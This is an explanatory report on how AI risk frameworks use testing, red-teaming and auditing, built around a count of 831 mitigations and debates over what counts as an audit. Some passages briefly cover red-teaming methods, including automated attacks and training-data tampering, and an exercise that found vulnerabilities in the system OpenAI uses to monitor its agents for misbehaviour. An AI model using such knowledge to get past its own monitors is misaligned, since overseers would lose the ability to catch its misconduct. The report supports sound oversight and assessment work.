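# Testing and Auditing in AI Risk Frameworks: Why They Are Proposed Most Often and What They Are Asked to Cover

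## What counts as a test, a red-team exercise and an audit

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before release, and governments and outside specialists check that work or run their own tests. The aim is to learn what a model can do, how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it, and whether its developer keeps its promises. Writers on AI governance treat this work as a kind of mitigation, which *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The paper sorts 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and puts more of them under "testing and auditing" than under any other heading. A framework is a published document with a structured list of measures for managing AI risk, such as government guidance, a research paper, an industry code or a bill.

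Saeri and colleagues use testing and auditing as a broad heading for internal and external evaluations of AI systems, infrastructure or compliance processes. It covers both a ten-minute automated quiz and a months-long inspection of a company's records. Readers therefore learn rather little from a framework's call for testing and auditing unless they also know who does the assessing, what they assess and when.

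### One release, several kinds of check

Suppose a company has trained a model and plans to release it next month. The model writes software very well, and some of the company's staff worry that it could help criminals break into computer networks.

The company might give the model fifty practice break-ins and count how many it completes. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. The company may already have set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop.

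It might also ask a group of hackers to use any trick they can find to get real help with an attack out of the model, which is called red-teaming. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes red-teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The hackers have no fixed list of tasks, and they report the ways they found to make the model fail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's formal use to the United States armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea.

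An audit examines a system or a company against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. Suppose a company has a published policy of releasing no model before a cyber evaluation, and it announces that its new model has passed. An auditor would ask for the test logs, interview the people who ran the tests, and write a conclusion on whether the company kept to its policy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. These audits can combine verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the cyber evaluation took place. Evaluation, defined broadly, measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The paper uses "assessment" for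 any work that involves either. Under these definitions, the fifty practice break-ins and the hackers' findings could both serve as evidence in an audit, but neither would be an audit on its own.

Assurance is the confidence an audit gives to people who could not check for themselves, such as an insurer or a hospital that wants to buy the model. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods.

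### Who does the assessing

The company's own staff can carry out all of these checks. They know the model best and have full access to it, but they also work for the firm that wants to sell it. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal red team may never recommend an extreme step such as blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce it.

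A contracted partner is one step further removed from the developer. In the example, this could be a security firm that the company hires to attack the model for three weeks. The firm brings new skills, but it works to the company's brief and has an interest in keeping its business. A third party, in the strict sense, is neither the developer nor a customer or partner with a stake in the result. A government institute that chooses its own cyber tests and reaches its own conclusion would qualify. Being paid by the developer does not by itself rule out independence, since financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit and still count as independent if they meet their profession's rules.

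Real arrangements often fall between these positions. Brundage and colleagues report that when frontier developers give outsiders non-public access, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the single model. It identifies a "collaborative auditor", who comes from outside the company but works with it to obtain information and access.

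The phrase "third party" has no fixed meaning. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department of the same company. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free from commercial or political influence. Two documents can therefore both call for third-party assessment of the cyber-capable model but mean quite different people.

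### What they assess, and when

The practice break-ins test a model, which is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. Users usually interact with a system, which combines the model with components such as a web browser, tools for running code, filters that block dangerous requests and software that watches for suspicious accounts. A model that scores modestly by itself may do much better with tools, and a dangerous model may do little harm behind good filters. An assessor can also examine the company's practices: who may use the unreleased version, how the company guards the model against theft, and who has authority to delay a launch.

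Most measurement assesses the model rather than the full system. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rismani and others in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Davis and colleagues also found that some researchers confuse the two. One group set out to audit AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier catches. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a finding about one part as enough to judge the risk of the whole system or organisation. In the running example, a reader would make an abstraction error by taking a reassuring cyber score as evidence that thieves could not copy the model from the company's servers.

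Some recent outside assessments cover more than the model itself. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research stress-tested the system OpenAI uses internally to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. In October and November METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is the company's written account of its own risks.

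When a model is tested matters as much as what is tested. During training, the company can test saved snapshots of the model to see whether its hacking ability is growing faster than expected. It can test again before its own engineers start using the model, which can happen long before public release. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise even when a model never appears in a public product. Frameworks differ on whether such internal use counts as deployment, so "pre-deployment testing" can mean testing before anyone uses the model or only before customers do.

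The familiar kind of assessment takes place just before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists a recent example, METR's pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR published a summary in June 2026. Assessment should continue after release because the company keeps changing the model, the software around it and the tools it can access. Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They found that assessments up to December 2025 were one-off, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

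### The many meanings of red-teaming

The documents that propose these measures use the terms loosely, and red-teaming is the clearest case. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, frequently under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Feffer and colleagues observed at the time that this definition didn't specify which risks a team should look for, who should belong to it, what resources it should have, or what should happen to its findings.

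They then looked at what people did under the name of red-teaming, using 104 research papers and six public exercises on models such as GPT-4, Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some exercises had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The teams were made up of hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, or language models that attacked other language models. Crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could reach the models only through a programming interface, where they could send prompts and read answers but not see the model's inner workings. Experts had looser limits, sometimes received versions without safety guardrails, and in two cases worked over six to seven months before release.

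These differences affect the results. Crowd workers with little time chose risks where they could succeed quickly, so harder risks could go untested. Breaking into a corporate network is slow, technical work, so an hour of casual prompting would probably reveal little about that risk. Yet the company in the example could truthfully say that its model had "undergone red-teaming" after either an afternoon with volunteers or six months with professional hackers.

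The research papers varied just as much. Of the 104 that Feffer and colleagues counted, 20 relied on people who wrote and judged attacks by hand, 42 added AI to that work, 14 used automated search to modify a prompt until it caused a failure, and 28 attacked a particular weak point such as a programming interface or a training step. The assumed attacker could only type prompts in some papers and could tamper with the training data in others. The survey dates from January 2024 and methods have changed since, but later papers describe the same inconsistency.

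Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming as imitating real-world attacks on complete systems in order to go beyond safety tests of the model alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds that most current work focuses narrowly on technical flaws in models, although the older practice was a broad exercise in critical thinking about a plan. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes public red-teaming whose main objective is a comprehensive view of everything harmful that a model or system might do. The organisers of the six exercises above, by contrast, seemed aware that they would not explore the whole range of risks.

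Many teams now automate red-teaming by having one AI model write the attacks and a second, the "judge", decide whether each attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that this makes red-teaming hard to tell apart from safety benchmarking, in which models answer a standard set of test questions. If a company runs ten thousand machine-written requests for malicious code against its model and reports the percentage that succeeded, the exercise is closer to an evaluation than to hackers searching for flaws, whatever the company calls it.

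There does seem to be a good reason to separate red-teaming from auditing. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security writers who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. Engineers who expect to be graded have a motive to keep quiet about the weak spots a red team most needs to know about.

### Audits that accountants would not call audits

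In finance, the word "audit" has firm rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the profession's standards, and its *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022) contains the general framework behind them. An audit is one type of assurance engagement, in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that must raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the matter.

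The framework has five elements, and all of them can be present in the cyber example. The first is the involvement of three parties, here the developer, the auditor, and the insurers or customers who will use the report. The second is an appropriate subject matter, such as the company's testing before release. The others are suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Suitable criteria look the hardest to provide. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A policy that promises "appropriate" cyber testing would be unlikely to meet that standard, since two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether the testing was appropriate.

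An internal check can sometimes count as assurance. A company's board may want assurance about work that lower management is responsible for, and the IAASB accepts that the responsible party and the users can belong to one organisation, as long as the responsible party is not the only user. Consulting falls outside the definition, as do "agreed-upon procedures", in which the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client beforehand and offers no overall conclusion. Reports on such work should not use the words "audit" or "assurance" in ways that could confuse readers.

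Several well-known exercises in AI do not meet these criteria. METR took part in early trials of GPT-4 and Claude, and some observers began to describe it as an auditor. METR rejected the label in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Its staff had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform the release decision. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. In the IAASB's terms, there was no report for outside users and not enough evidence for a conclusion.

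The research literature uses the word "audit" even more loosely. Davis and colleagues compared their 58 documents with audits in aerospace, which require independent external auditors, a recognised standard, and evidence about the whole system when the fault lies in the whole system. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The reviewers concluded that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. Their sample makes that result more likely, because about two thirds of the documents propose a method without applying an existing one, and the search left out the standards of the main international bodies. The review is better evidence about how researchers use the word than about what commercial auditors do.

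Even careful writers define "audit" and "assurance" differently. Kim and colleagues use "audit" narrowly, for an examination of a system's outcomes that mostly happens after deployment and tends to be punitive. They use "assurance" broadly, for constructive work on both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. Brundage and colleagues define an audit more widely, as covering a company's systems, records and decisions, and reserve "assurance" for the confidence that results. An accountant might object to both sets of definitions, and would probably say that some of the improvement work Kim and colleagues call assurance sounds like consulting.

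Scorecards also use these terms loosely. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades national capacity, groups red-teaming, system-level evaluation and "safety auditing capacity" under one heading. The four criteria under that heading cover published red-team results, arrangements for assessment before release, published system-level results and official guidance on methods, but not whether anyone has carried out an audit.

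Some AI audits rest on law or a formal standard. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 specifies who may audit and certify a company's AI management system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) finds that both address the auditor's independence from the company but set no minimum for the evidence behind the result. Frontier AI auditing is less settled. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", but in the same paper they count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

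## How the mitigations were counted, and what the count shows

The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which collects and classifies published material on AI risks, counted 831 mitigations. Saeri and colleagues released a first version of the count in July 2025, and their December paper has the same figures. They wanted to give managers, regulators and auditors a shared list because each existing framework has its own jargon and gaps. They used a rapid evidence scan, which is quicker and less thorough than a systematic review. They plan a full review next, but the project's web page, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, still lists the same 831 items.

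### Thirteen documents picked by hand

The team used purposive sampling, choosing documents they judged relevant rather than searching the literature exhaustively. They began with documents they knew from earlier projects, followed up the references, watched the social media accounts of relevant authors and organisations, and searched for other work by well-known people in the field. A document qualified if it was public, dated from 2023 to 2025 and set out a framework or another structured list of mitigations. They screened candidates informally and excluded documents not in English and measures for particular sectors, such as banking or health care.

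Four of the documents come from public bodies: a profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. Two more are surveys of experts about lists of possible measures, by Schuett and others (2023) and Uuk and others (2024). The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades six companies. The remaining six are the first International AI Safety Report, a standards profile by Barrett and others, research frameworks by Campos and others and by Eisenberg and others, a catalogue of risk sources and measures by Gipiškis and others, and a paper by Casper and others on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy.

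The 13 documents are not fully independent. The Barrett profile follows NIST's general framework for AI risk management. Dreksler co-wrote both expert surveys, and Casper co-wrote both the paper on evidence-based policy and the International AI Safety Report. Following references from one document to the next also tends to turn up work that shares the same ideas, and most of the documents come from the US, the EU or the UK. Their agreement on testing is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 13 independent groups would be.

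### From documents to items, and from items to categories

The researchers went through each document and copied out every action that met their definition of a mitigation. They gave each action an identifier, a name and a description, using the document's own words where available.

The team had hoped that AI assistants would do much of this work. Partway through, it found that the assistants sometimes missed mitigations, sometimes merged several into one, and occasionally invented them. The team then went back through the documents by hand to check for missing or invented mitigations. Using the assistants to suggest a category for each item worked better, because a person reviewed every suggestion.

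The categories came from trial and error. The team took the items from four documents and tried sorting them in five ways: by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by which risk the action addresses, and by whether it targets the technology or the people around it. A mixture of the life-cycle and technology-or-people approaches fitted the most items. The team sorted the items this way, changed the categories to fit whatever was left over, and tried the new version on another document. After three rounds they had four broad categories and 23 subcategories, which they then applied to the whole set.

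Sixteen items still fit no subcategory. Some were about image or lobbying, such as "avoiding hype" and "testimonies to policymakers", and others described a general condition of a company, such as a safety-first culture. One of the 16, from the Barrett profile, bears directly on testing. It recommends that developers apply risk controls throughout a system's life, with auditing, red-teaming and staged release as the examples. Presumably it touched too many subcategories to fit in any one.

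### The leading and the rare subcategories

The table shows the five largest subcategories, with three smaller ones for comparison.

| Subcategory | Items | Share of 831 | Frameworks (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7% | 7 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 6% | 9 |
| Risk disclosure | 44 | 5% | 11 |
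| Third-party system access | 19 | 2% | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 8 | 1% | 3 |

The two most common categories, testing and auditing followed by risk management, together make up 30% of all items, and the third is far less common. Protections against conflicts of interest, such as limits on the stake an investor can hold or safeguards against shareholder pressure, are among the least common, with only three frameworks proposing them.

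The database has about 14 testing items for every item on model alignment, which covers technical methods for getting a system to follow human values and intentions. Saeri and colleagues highlight this shortage because they regard alignment as fundamental to preventing catastrophic risks. Part of the gap arises because methods such as filtering a model's outputs, or training it to withstand attacks, are counted as model safety engineering, which has 38 items. But even combined, all the technical and security measures in the database come to 101 items, fewer than testing and auditing alone.

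The method probably favours testing somewhat, because the researchers looked for discrete actions. They acknowledge that this approach "naturally privileges observable actions". A recommendation to commission a red-team exercise is easier to extract as an item than a workplace where engineers feel safe reporting bad news.

### How firm is first place?

Testing and auditing leads risk management by two items, 127 to 125. Moving one item from testing to risk management would tie them, and moving a second would reverse the order. Risk management also appears in all 13 frameworks, while testing appears in 12.

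Two items is a very small margin for a classification that depends on human judgement. The six subcategories under transparency and accountability add up to 173, but the published total for that category is 171, an error of the same size. The error doesn't appear to affect testing or risk management, since the subcategories in those categories add up correctly, but it suggests that nobody should put much weight on a difference of two.

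The boundaries between categories matter much more. The researchers list red-teaming, third-party audits and evaluations of dangerous capabilities as examples of testing and auditing. But they list "independent risk assessments" under risk management, "third-party capability assessments" under third-party system access, and "hierarchical auditing" under model safety engineering. If a framework asks a developer to let an outside laboratory measure how well a new model can break into computer networks, a reader could reasonably file that under testing, as a capability evaluation, or under access, as a third-party assessment.

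Adding all 19 access items to testing would raise its count to 146, but this would be too generous because some access measures, such as legal protection for independent researchers, only make assessment possible. Saeri and colleagues name four subcategories that overlap with risk management: safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure, post-deployment monitoring and societal impact assessment. Together with risk management itself, these hold 278 items. Testing comes to 184 when combined with third-party access and model safety engineering, the two subcategories that overlap with it apart from risk management. Risk management is therefore clearly ahead on the broadest reading of both terms.

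Splitting the categories could also change their order. Saeri and colleagues are considering dividing testing and auditing by stage (before or after deployment), by assessor (internal or external), or by what is assessed. If they split it in two and left risk management whole, testing could stay first only if nearly all of its 127 items fell into one of the two new categories. They may also divide risk management, which they find just as loosely defined. In the Schuett survey, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest rate for any practice, and Schuett and others concluded that many didn't know what it was.

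Some of the 127 items involve companies testing their own products rather than outside scrutiny. The paper gives no separate figures for internal and external assessment, so the share of each is unknown.

### A few long documents supply most of the items

NIST's profile contributed 203 items and the UK government's document 170, which together make up 45% of the database. The five longest lists account for three quarters of it. Senate Bill 1047, with 10 items, the Casper paper, with 15, and the draft European code, with 16, are among the shortest.

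Each line in a list counts as one item, but some writers divide their lists much more finely than others. A guidance document might split one red-team exercise into a dozen steps, which count as a dozen items, while a bill might cover the same exercise in one demanding clause, which counts as one. The count also gives a suggestion the same weight as a legal duty.

One way to correct for this would be to give each framework the same total weight. Each item in the California bill would then carry a tenth of its document's weight, and each item in NIST's profile about 0.5 per cent, so one testing clause in the bill would count as much as 20 testing items from NIST. Such a recount could easily change the order of the top two. The public database has the information needed for a recount, because it links every item to its source framework, but the paper has no table showing how the 127 testing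 items divide among the 12 frameworks.

The number of frameworks that mention each subcategory is a rough substitute. By that measure, risk management ranks first and testing second. Four subcategories tie for third, with 11 frameworks each: safety decision frameworks (rules that constrain development or release, such as triggers for a pause), security for models and infrastructure, risk disclosure, and incident reporting. Data governance drops from third by item count to joint twelfth, because its 57 items come from only seven frameworks.

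Testing and auditing ranks near the top on either measure, and it would have to lose 71 of its 127 items to fall behind data governance in the item count. It is safe to call it one of the two kinds of mitigation that these frameworks propose most. It ranks first on its own only in the item count, and only with the categories drawn as they are.

### Which measures are tied to which risks

A company worried about misinformation needs different tests from one worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the frameworks often don't specify which risk each proposed test is meant to address.

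Saeri and colleagues found that seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks. Eisenberg and others, for example, pair a control called "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Two more documents only imply the link through the wording of their measures, as the UK document does with "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities". The other four have no such link: the International AI Safety Report, the Campos framework, the Casper paper and the California bill.

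The share is higher when counted by item, since the seven explicit documents supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, or 65%. But at most 65% of the mitigations are tied to a risk, because a document that generally maps its measures to risks may still include some with no risk attached. Saeri and colleagues report that many of the mitigations they extracted don't specify a risk, and they call a full mapping a critical next step. In April 2026, when *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) described a new search tool for the initiative's databases, Michaels was still exploring a systematic link between the initiative's lists of risks and mitigations.

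### A thousand governance documents

Thirteen documents make a small sample. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains a much larger collection called AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents on AI. In April 2026 the MIT group and CSET released an updated mapping of more than 1,000 of these documents.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) classifies documents by risk, actor, industry sector, stage of the AI life cycle, legislative status and technical scope. It does not count how many documents call for testing, so it can neither confirm nor overturn the ranking of mitigations.

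The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* gives some idea of which risks lawmakers and standard-setters write about. The risks covered in the most documents are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failures, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Those covered in the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. An assessor can test a system for security flaws, unreliable behaviour and leaks of private data. It is much harder to see how testing a single model would reveal that AI was concentrating power in a few hands.

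"Coverage" here means the amount of discussion. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the same data, describes a score from 1 to 3, on which good coverage needs clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description. A document could meet that standard without requiring anyone to act.

A language model assigned the scores, and its reliability is still uncertain. In an earlier pilot on about 950 documents, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. They have since found that the model tends to score a document as covering a risk merely because it uses governance language. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

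The collection also consists mostly of English-language documents from the US federal government, and many of its documents are proposals. The initiative warns against treating them as representative of AI governance worldwide. The larger sample therefore does little to correct the narrow geography of the original 13.

### What organisations did after something went wrong

Saeri and colleagues stress that how often a mitigation appears in their count does not necessarily reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it. They also did not assess whether the mitigations work, what they cost, or how they affect one another. Two later studies applied the same taxonomy to what is publicly known about organisations' practices.

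In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues objected that the taxonomy was based entirely on published frameworks and not on real incidents. They gathered 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI failures and harms. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to extract any responses the articles described, and it found responses in 6,893 articles. The model then gave each article's responses up to five labels. The researchers created nine new subcategories for responses that didn't fit the existing 23.

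The articles received 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. Many of the new labels describe withdrawals and restrictions. Air Canada, for instance, suspended its chatbot entirely after an incident that cost it US$482 in refund liabilities. Others cover lawsuits, fines, compensation, exclusion from markets, and training or support for the people affected. Popchanovska and colleagues also describe the result as a 67% expansion, because the 9,629 new labels equal 67% of the 14,365 old ones.

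Some of the 40% comes from how mitigations are defined. One of the new categories is "avoidance and denial", in which a company rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred. Neither makes harm less likely or less severe, so neither is a mitigation as Saeri and colleagues define the term. Popchanovska and colleagues describe the category as a way to limit liability. In one of their examples, the mitigations the model extracted from an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app include YouTube's apology as well as the removal of more than 50 channels.

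Other new labels overlap with old ones. The original taxonomy already lists emergency shutdown and rollback as examples of incident response, and these are similar to taking a product offline. Popchanovska and colleagues also created a subcategory called "incident investigation", which includes compliance audits, internal reviews and vulnerability assessments after an incident. Much of that would fit the original definition of testing and auditing, so the testing label in their study is narrower than the one applied to the 127 items.

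The written results don't report a separate share for testing and auditing. A low share would be hard to interpret anyway, because news stories about a failure describe what people did afterwards, and most testing is supposed to happen before. If a red team finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it before release, there is usually no incident to report. Courts and regulators also carry out some of the responses in the new categories, while the 13 frameworks were written mostly with AI developers in mind.

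The labels deserve some caution. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen articles by hand and judged a label correct when they agreed on it among themselves, but they report no error rate. When they changed the instructions to the model, the share of labels in each category moved by only 1 to 3%. That shows the labeling was consistent, but the model could have made the same mistakes under each set of instructions. The paper also doesn't describe any step for merging reports of the same event from different databases.

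The study still suggests that lists drawn from frameworks describe how to prepare for harm better than how to respond to it, and that once an AI system has caused public harm, organisations and authorities often turn to measures those lists barely mention.

### What large companies disclose

The second study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), looked at what companies publish about themselves. It covered the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value, plus a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first round of coding, and people reviewed every classification.

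They also coded the mitigations that companies reported, using a draft of the same taxonomy, and meant to match each one to the risk it addressed. Companies rarely gave enough detail for that, so the researchers published only one summary figure, which was that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation. They did not break this figure down by type of mitigation, so it doesn't show how many of the 71 test or audit their AI systems.

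In the same study, only 68 of those 100 companies acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three must have described measures against AI risk without acknowledging any risk on the list.

Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the centralisation of power, a risk that the governance documents also tend to neglect. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

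Public documents are an imperfect guide to practice, because a company may test its systems carefully and publish nothing about it, or describe an impressive programme that hardly exists. The researchers invited 178 companies to correct errors or add documents, but only 16 responded. The sample also includes only companies with publicly traded shares, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. These are among the developers that the 13 frameworks most directly address, so the figure of 71 is a poor measure of whether frontier developers follow the frameworks.

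Better reporting forms might close part of the gap. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, 24 organisations submitted the first structured reports on how they manage AI risks, and reviewers found them vague and hard to compare. A revised form with more specific questions came out in May 2026. Saeri and colleagues judge that a company could still complete it without naming any risk it faces or the measure it uses against that risk.

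## Why frameworks propose testing so often, and when a test lowers risk

Saeri and colleagues counted what the 13 frameworks propose but did not ask the writers why they proposed it. Much of the background to those choices is well documented, but the writers' motives mostly have to be inferred from it, and several explanations could be true at once.

### What developers and outsiders cannot see

AI developers cannot work out what a new model will be able to do the way an engineer can calculate from a bridge's design roughly how much weight it will bear. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in a model's abilities between one round of tests and the next. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it could not predict that margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Without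 reliable predictions, developers have to train a model and test it to find out what it can do.

Experts have similar doubts about forecasting. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists. Some thought that methods for assessing a model before it is trained were still too immature. Several believed that assessing a finished model could work, at least for risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The difficulty of prediction is therefore documented. It probably led frameworks to propose tests, but that is an inference.

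The usual argument for auditing AI companies, as opposed to testing their models, is that outsiders lack the developer's information. Brundage and colleagues write that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose that an auditor see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. They don't think publishing everything would solve the problem, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Some of the group work for organisations that assess models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in the proposal.

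Testing also supplies information that other measures need. A developer can't apply a rule to stop at a certain level of ability until someone measures that ability. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts about 50 practices in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and at least seven depend on knowing how capable or how safe a model is. These include pausing training if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" appear, containing models that have them, matching security and outside scrutiny to a model's capabilities, and withholding a powerful model's weights from the public unless the developer can show that releasing them is safe.

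This is the best documented of the explanations, because the measures' wording shows the dependence. Almost any framework with a conditional rule has this reason to include testing. But the dependence doesn't explain why testing accounts for 127 items, since a single well-specified test could provide results for several rules.

### Borrowed models, easy agreement and shared authors

Framework authors borrow testing and auditing from other industries, but this can't explain why they propose testing more often than other measures. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with consumer products, corporate accounts and food supply chains, all of which they say receive more rigorous outside scrutiny. When Uuk and colleagues chose measures for their survey, their criteria included agreement with standard risk management and evidence of past effectiveness in related fields. Incident reporting has an equally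 good model in aviation, and the experts in the Uuk survey rated it at least as highly as audits, yet it makes up only 30 of the 831 items counted.

AI auditing that copies another industry's model can also copy its faults. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

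Testing may also meet less resistance than other measures because it leaves the release decision with the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, under which the company will work with outsiders to stress-test its safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and if good testers are available. An internal safety group may also ask for independent expert opinions, which it reviews along with other evidence.

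The claim that companies resist testing less is still an inference, and the survey evidence for it is mixed. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents from AI companies in the Schuett survey averaged 1.4 on pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, against 1.9 for everyone else. On notifying a government before deployment, they averaged 0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for people from civil society. But they agreed more than other respondents (0.9 against 0.4) with a rule against releasing models far more capable than any existing one, which would constrain their employers considerably. None of these differences was statistically significant.

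At least some of the testing proposals began as company practice, which would make them easy to accept. Schuett and colleagues drew some of their statements from what companies already did, such as risk assessments before deployment, and others from what companies had announced, such as third-party model audits. Uuk and colleagues note that their top-rated measures overlap with voluntary commitments that leading companies had already made.

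In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for legislation on testing and auditing and describes a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. That fits the idea that companies prefer testing to stopping development. But Amodei also asks for legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, so a preference for easy measures can't be the full explanation.

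Finally, framework authors read, cite and survey one another. The Uuk survey lists the sources behind each of its 27 measures, and 22 of the measures cite the Schuett survey, the UK government's guidance or the Barrett profile, all among the 13 counted frameworks. One of its criteria for including a measure was that experts had recommended it before. Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, who co-wrote the Barrett profile, answered the Schuett survey. Three of the Uuk survey's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which also produced the AI Safety Index, another of the counted frameworks.

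The overlap is documented, and it helps explain why the frameworks resemble one another. It doesn't explain why testing in particular spread from list to list, since people can copy any idea, good or bad. The need for test results as an input seems a more likely original reason, and citation seems to explain much of the repetition.

### What two groups of experts said

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, and 51 (55.4%) replied. The respondents rated how far they agreed that "AGI labs" should follow each of the 50 practices. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey also applied the term to Microsoft and Meta. Half of the respondents took 11 minutes or less to complete the survey.

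Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, with risk assessment before deployment, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits and red-teaming. But agreement was high across the whole list, averaging 85.2% per practice, and only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. The mean scores show the differences between kinds of testing more clearly.

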